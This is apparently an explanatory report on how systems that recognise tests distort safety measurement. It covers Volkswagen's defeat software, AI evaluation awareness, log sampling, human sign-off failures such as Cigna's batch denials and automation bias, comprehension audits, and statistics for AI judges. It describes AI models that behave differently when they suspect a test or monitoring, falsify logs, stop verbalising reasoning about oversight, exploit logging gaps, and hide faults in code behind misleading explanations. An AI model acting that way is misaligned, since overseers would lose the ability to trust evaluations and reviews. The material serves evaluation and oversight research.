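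The two worst cars also went through the official driving cycle on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. Both passed, with emissions of about half the limit or less. The report doesn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested, which were too few to support a claim about a whole fleet. High emissions on the road don't prove cheating either, since a car may cope badly with hills. But two of the cars had passed in the laboratory and failed badly on ordinary roads, and regulators wanted to know why. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the federal and Californian regulators uncovered the software after the study raised the question. The EPA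 issued its notice on 18 September 2015.

A week later the agency told all carmakers that it was adding checks for such software to its own tests, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). A European Commission working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval of new models, according to ICCT (2014). Road tests are harder for software to recognise because they consist of ordinary driving.

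### What a recognised test measures

Suppose a system sorts its situations into tests and ordinary use, correctly or not. It then has two failure rates:

f_T = P(failure | the system believes it is being tested)

f_U = P(failure | the system believes it is in ordinary use)

For a car, "believes" means only that the software has classified the situation. A test that the system always recognises estimates f_T. The failure rate in deployment is

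q f_T + (1 − q) f_U,

where q is the share of real situations that the system mistakes for tests. Nothing in probability theory connects f_T to f_U, so the deployment rate can differ from the test result by any amount. For the Volkswagens, f_T was close to 0 and f_U close to 1.

If the system recognises only some of the tests, the auditor has a smaller sample than she thinks. When it recognises a share r of n tests, only n(1 − r) of them provide evidence about f_U, and the zero-failure bound on f_U rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − r)). A thousand clean tests then give a bound of 0.3% if the system recognises none of them, 3% if it recognises 90%, and about 26% if it recognises 99%. These figures assume that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical, but those tests may be the mildest, because scenarios that offer a chance to do great harm tend to look contrived.

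An AI model may instead behave worse in a test than in real use, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also mistake real use for a test, and some Claude models have acted harmfully while saying that their environment was simulated.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. The simplest way to look for it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of OpenAI's o3 model, which sometimes wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In one scenario, the model had a reason to falsify a log. In another, the researchers asked it to show a safety board the answers it had given privately in a survey.

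The remarks became more common while OpenAI was training o3 to perform tasks better, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the share of alignment tests the model identified as such in its output rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. The original study had also found that these remarks affected how often the model misbehaved.

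A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting only its written remarks underestimates its awareness. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the report it published with the model in June 2026, describes the model's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers with access to a model's activations can look there for signs of unstated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of six models.

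Another method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the user seemed to need the answer, and scored the transcript by the share of replies that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

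These scores depend on details of the method. Every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts could change the ranking. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on awareness because they think a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But a model could hide the ability by answering dishonestly, and nobody has tested for that.

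Some suspicion doesn't make a test less representative, because an agent that finds a certain kind of task odd in a test will find it odd in real use too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore compares test runs of a coding agent with real runs by the institute's own staff, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the Beam model, makes a similar comparison. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a test of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, where remarking on the attempt may be useful.

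### Whether awareness changes behaviour

When a model often recognises that it is being tested, an evaluator can be left unable to interpret the results. The results are not necessarily wrong, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. In January 2026 Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said that it was in a test. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo did not believe that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

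To find out whether awareness of being tested matters, researchers have to change it. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 by suppressing the activations associated with recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic offers two explanations, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests, or thinking about tests may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment. The suppression also reduced what the model said about tests more than it reduced unstated awareness, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

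Telling a model that it is in a test is easier. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers only one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most informative of the changes tried in an earlier post. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied whether models' own values bias their answers, found that a similar note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models it tested. Such a note may also work as a reminder to be careful, so these results don't show how a model behaves when it becomes suspicious without being told.

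Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test. It also cites a finding that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently between models.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. Unexpectedly, all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

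The models' behaviour depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They heeded the warning in 61% of the runs where they guessed the test's purpose correctly. They did so in only 23% of the runs where they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, a developer who assumed that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer would have corrected this result in the wrong direction. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that such awareness can lead it to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use.

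Anthropic now tries to measure the effect using the model's internal activations. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript from the company's automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored how strongly signs of test awareness were connected to a particular choice the model made. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card doesn't report how awareness changed those choices, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether to raise or lower their estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in use.

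### Reading real transcripts afterwards

A company can avoid part of this problem by sampling transcripts of real work after the work is finished, which is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. The agent was working for a real customer, so there was no test to recognise, and by the time reviewers pick its transcript, it can no longer change what it did.

But ordinary work offers few chances to do serious harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of the company's transcripts gives the agent such a chance. The million transcripts contain 100 of these, and a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Reviewers would need to see 300 to show that the agent misuses fewer than 1% of its chances, which would mean reading about 3 million transcripts. They could instead search the million transcripts for these chances and read all 100. Even if the agent behaved well every time, it might still misuse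 up to 3% of such chances in future.

Privacy also limits which conversations auditors can sample. The main experiments in the OpenAI research described below left out business customers, temporary chats, software that uses the models directly, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

A model may also behave well wherever it expects someone to read its logs. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, with average differences of about 5 to 50 percentage points. The ten included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini, and the choices were hypothetical.

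Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works where data retention is sensitive and might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. A sample of logs would then estimate how often the model fails when it expects someone to read them, so the formula for recognised tests applies again. In a company that read everything, such a model might never misbehave. It becomes dangerous when it finds a gap in the logging, or wrongly thinks it has found one.

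So far, models have rarely written about oversight in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about monitoring or grading in roughly 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They warn that models could learn to stop writing it down. In the log-falsification scenario, later training cut this reasoning from 55% of o3's runs to 3% and falsification from 95% to under 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had really improved or had only stopped mentioning the oversight.

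### Tests built from real traffic

Reading logs can reveal a fault only after a model is in use. To get similar evidence before release, OpenAI builds tests from old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies serves as a forecast of the rate after release. After release, the same grader checks real traffic to test the forecast.

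The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To compare awareness, the researchers had GPT-5.2 produce transcripts in conventional tests and in simulated conversations, and set both beside its real traffic:

| Sign of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 | Conventional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
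| The model says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If a model recognised tests during its runs as often as the second copy did afterwards, at most 11 of 1,000 clean results would come from runs that the model mistook for real use.

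When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on those prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using the simulation, partly because many rates barely changed.

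The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the software that ran the simulation and the live system. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

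Agents are harder to simulate because they open files, run commands and wait for results. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge, comparing a real and a simulated continuation side by side. At first, it picked the simulated one as real only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the actual code, records of past commands and read-only copies of network services. A stronger judge might notice more. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

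Outside auditors can use the same method with public data, though less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. This would help evaluators when a company refuses to share its logs, at least for chat, but nobody has shown that it works for agents.

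Realistic tests do not remove the sampling problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces. But old conversations may contain nothing like the situations that a new model's abilities or tools will create. Developers have to construct those situations themselves, and the model may then recognise the test again.

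## Human sign-off: insurance denials and AI-written code

Many organisations have a person approve each output of an automated system before it takes effect. This sign-off covers every output, so it avoids the sampling problem. It also happens during ordinary work, so the system has no separate test to recognise. The protection it gives depends on what the person does before signing.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

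Many US states require a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna did this. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. A program compared claims with the list and marked mismatches for denial. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

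According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not stop anyone from getting care, because the reviews came after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. Patients in California sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true,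 so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked.

If the former employees are right, a signature showed only that an authorised doctor had submitted the batch. It was not evidence that a denial was medically sound, because the doctor would have signed an unsound one just as quickly. Suppose 10% of a program's denials are wrong. If a doctor reads the files and stops 80% of the wrong denials and 5% of the sound ones, about 2% of the denials she signs will be wrong. If she signs everything, 10% of them will be wrong.

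The reporting doesn't establish how many of Cigna's denials were wrong, and the number of appeals wouldn't have shown it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials had been wrong, and those patients had appealed at that rate, Cigna would have heard from 1,500 of them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found, seven months after the test, that it had been medically necessary.

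### Why careful reviewers miss rare items

Even people who look carefully often miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects, made to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

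Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found several causes. After many images with nothing in them, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses are slips by searchers who get used to answering "no" and press the button too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses mainly to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people.

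Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

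The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists there knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that this knowledge would probably have made them less careful than they were with apparently real patients. An auditor who tests reviewers on a set in which half the items are failures is therefore likely to overestimate their sensitivity. In this case, the estimate would have been 88% instead of 70%.

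Harmful transcripts may be much rarer than cancers. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These experiments all used images. The effect may be larger or smaller for people reading transcripts or programs, but boredom and a habit of finding nothing are likely to affect them too.

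### Planted guns in airport luggage

Many countries require airports to plant false threats during baggage screening. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was false, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. The planted threats measure how often screeners detect threats during ordinary work, rather than in a laboratory test. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could assess radiologists in the same way.

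Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that rarely appeared, and added trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

The improvement was limited to targets like the planted ones. In one experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a version with eye tracking, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

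Other remedies have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Later studies disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the effect. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

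A company that plants examples of known harms among its transcripts can therefore expect reviewers to stay alert to similar harms. But an adversary who knew or guessed what the company planted would do something that looked different.

### Agreeing with the machine

A reviewer may simply accept a decision that a program has already made. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

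Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists therefore did worst on the mistakes that a human reviewer is mainly there to catch.

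*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which an AI system read each mammogram before a radiologist did. The radiologists missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and in 32 of those the AI had missed it too. This doesn't prove that the radiologists were following the AI, because most of the cancers were small or faint and would have been hard for any reader. In the other 13, the AI had marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed it, so people can also err by overruling an AI that is right.

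### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless rely on a human reviewer to make automated decisions safe. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, so the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

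Green was writing about governments, but his second objection also applies to Cigna's system if the former employees described it accurately. State rules required a doctor's review, and the doctors' signatures made a program's output look like medical judgement.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, though more carefully than many earlier rules. It will require developers of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

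Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers must understand. It also doesn't set the share of errors they must catch or the number of decisions one person may approve in an hour. A regulator could ask companies to plant errors and report how many their reviewers stopped, which would give evidence of the share they catch.

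There are still good reasons to keep a responsible person. Someone needs the authority to stop a faulty system, and the people it harms need someone who must answer to them. Responsibility may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and others (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

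But accountability is unfair, and probably useless, if the person can't do the job. The researcher M. C. Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control a "moral crumple zone." The person who signs needs enough time to examine the evidence and the freedom to refuse. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors had neither the patient files nor the time.

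### More code than people can review

Software companies traditionally use sign-off too. An engineer submits a proposed change to a program as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI agents now write pull requests faster than people can read them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The company roughly reached that goal in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The work of reviewing them changed as follows:

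| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | – | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | – | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People did not review less in total. If the number of pull requests tripled while the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a comment still rose by about two thirds. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

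A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures count only faults that someone has noticed, so a fault that an agent deliberately hid would not affect them until someone found it.

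Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. For changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, although it also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. Attention seems to have declined mainly because there was so much more code to review. The company He and colleagues studied did not limit its developers' use of AI tools, so the change there may have been larger than at most companies.

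Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026, using between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the later period. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

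The share of pull requests with a formal human review held up better. It was about 80% for those without detectable AI use and typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The share was lowest, under 30%, for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. These comparisons are rough because many developers leave no trace of their AI use. Comments per line are also only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add.

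### Reading the agent's own explanation

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI think this makes the review less independent. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they found that a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to accept the agent's stated intention and judge the code by it. Even a skilled reviewer may do this.

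They also describe a slower problem. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, reviewers start to judge what is normal by that material. If the agents consistently overlook some kind of error, their tests will miss it too.

These conclusions come from an analysis of documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using methods that engineers developed for aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works. The researchers ran no experiment, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown. A company could measure it by planting faults in pull requests and showing the agent's explanation to only half the reviewers. One of the methods also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, which isn't true of an agent that is deliberately working around its controls. Such an agent could write an explanation that steers the reviewer away from the harmful lines.

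### Asking staff to explain the work

Some staff at the leading AI companies say they no longer read the code. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," wrote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, in a statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Anthropic reports that its Claude models lead part of its research, under a definition in which a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person could do all of this without understanding the work.

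A proposed "comprehension audit" tests whether anyone at an AI company understands a given piece of its work. Independent auditors choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. After studying it, they call the people responsible to a meeting, with too little notice for them to learn the material first. The staff may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer questions without AI help. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person must be able to answer on each important point. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts in general can't.

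If the team fails, the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, which is meant to encourage honest answers.

The auditors would pick some of the work because it looked risky and some at random. For the random part, Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits give a chosen probability of finding at least one failure:

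| Chance of finding a failure | Audits if 25% of the work would fail | Audits if 10% would fail | Audits if 5% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| 99% | 17 | 44 | 90 |

All nine figures are correct. They come from the same formula as the number of transcripts a company must read, rounded up. For a 5% failure rate and a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives 44.9, so 45 audits are needed. If only 1% of the work would fail, the three figures rise to 69, 230 and 459.

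Bodkin and colleagues suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number. But even if all 17 found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 16%, so nobody might understand one in six pieces of work. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, they would need 65 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of detection at a 5% failure rate. Bluffing and last-minute study could make auditors miss more failures. No AI company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

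Random audits are much more likely to catch a widespread loss of understanding than a single hidden fault. Suppose a company finishes 2,000 pieces of work in a quarter. If nobody understands 500 of them, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of those 500. If an agent has hidden a fault in just one piece, 17 audits have a 0.85% chance of including it.

Even if they picked it, they might not find the fault, because they would be testing what the staff know. The team could explain the design correctly and pass without anyone noticing the one line the agent had disguised. A staff member who had planted the fault might understand the work better than anyone else.

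## Experiments on AI systems as judges of other AI systems

An AI reviewer can read far more than any team of auditors. If a company has one read all of its million transcripts, there is no sampling error left, only the reviewer's own errors. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI monitors on their own agents, so it matters in practice how often such reviewers make mistakes.

Suppose again that 100 of the million transcripts are harmful, and that the AI reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful transcripts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Despite the low false-alarm rate, only about one flag in twelve is a real failure, because harmless transcripts are so much more common. If only ten transcripts were harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real.

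The reviewer still helps a great deal. If the company's staff read 1,000 random transcripts, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. If they read the 1,090 flagged transcripts instead, they see 90 failures. They may also be more alert, since the luggage and mammogram experiments found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

### The transcripts that nobody flagged

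The other ten harmful transcripts are among the roughly 999,000 that the reviewer did not flag, a rate of about 1 in 100,000. To show by human reading that the rate is lower than that, the company would need to read about 300,000 transcripts without finding a failure, according to the rule of three, or about 259,000 with the finite-population formula. Since there are ten failures, the readers would probably find one before finishing. The AI reviewer has removed most of the failures, so those that remain are rarer and harder to detect by sampling than the original set.

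Staff learn very little about the reviewer from a smaller check of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 1,000 of them and find nothing, up to about 3,000 failures could remain, so the reviewer's sensitivity could be as low as 3%. If they find one of the ten, they will estimate that about 1,000 remain and that the sensitivity is 8%. No result from a sample of that size would give them the true figure of 90%.

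Planted failures give a better estimate for less work. If the company plants 100 and the reviewer flags 90, the 95% interval for the reviewer's sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. If staff then confirm 90 real failures among the reviewer's other flags, the company can estimate that the reviewer missed between 5 and 19 more. This works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. Suppose the file holds 100 real failures and an adversary's disguise halves the reviewer's sensitivity to them, to 45%. Staff will confirm 45 failures, divide by the 90% they measured, and conclude that the file held only 50.

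People can rarely find 100 natural failures for this test. Mohl and colleagues also recommend about 100 confirmed examples for measuring sensitivity, and point out that if a tenth of transcripts have the fault, people must read about 1,000 to find that many. At the company's failure rate, they would have to read all one million transcripts.

### Correcting a judge's estimate of a rate

Many researchers use a language model as a "judge", which grades the output of other models, and report the share of answers it marks as bad. That share is misleading because it mixes real faults with false alarms. Let h be the true share of faulty transcripts, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The share it flags is

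a = sh + f(1 − h),

and solving for h gives

h = (a − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires s and f to differ (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026), since a judge that flags good and bad transcripts equally often provides no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in a, s and f.

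The correction works well for common faults. Suppose the agent claims in 20% of transcripts to have tested code that it never ran. A judge with a sensitivity (s) of 90% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5% flags 22% of the million. People label 500 random transcripts, about 100 of them faulty, and use these to estimate s and f. The formula gives 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' method. Without the judge, the 500 human labels would give a margin of 3.5 points, and people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to reach 2.4.

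Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human labels with many AI ones. It starts with the human figure and uses the judge's labels to adjust for how the sample differs from the whole file. Suppose people find the fault in 19% of the 500 transcripts, while the judge flags 21% of the same 500 and 22% of the whole file. The sample seems to have a slightly lower fault rate than the whole file, so the estimate rises by one point to 20%. The margin of error in this example is about two points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a refined version, PPI++, which multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

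Both methods fail for the 100 harmful transcripts. The reviewer flags 0.109% of the file, and almost all of those flags are false alarms. If the company knows that the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 100 harmful transcripts. If it believes the rate is 0.09%, it gets 211, and if it believes the rate is 0.11%, it gets a negative number. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless transcripts. Even then, chance variation in the number of false alarms would leave the estimate uncertain by about 70 transcripts either way.

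Prediction-powered inference does no better with 1,000 human labels. The sample will probably contain no harmful transcripts, so the estimate depends on how many false alarms it includes. In the simplest version, without the extra factor, the company would estimate 1,090 harmful transcripts if the reviewer had flagged none of the 1,000, 90 if it had flagged one, and a negative number if it had flagged two.

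When failures are rare, the company should therefore have people read every flag. They can then discard the false alarms, so the company only has to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

### Using one correction for several models

Labelling is expensive, so a company may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it audits. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid for new material if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an item is good or bad. Under the same condition, prediction-powered inference can still give wrong estimates for new material, because it needs labels from the kind of material the company is auditing.

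Fiedler tested what happens when a judge finds one model's mistakes easier to recognise than another's, using exam questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The gap was much smaller on mathematics questions, with scores of 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

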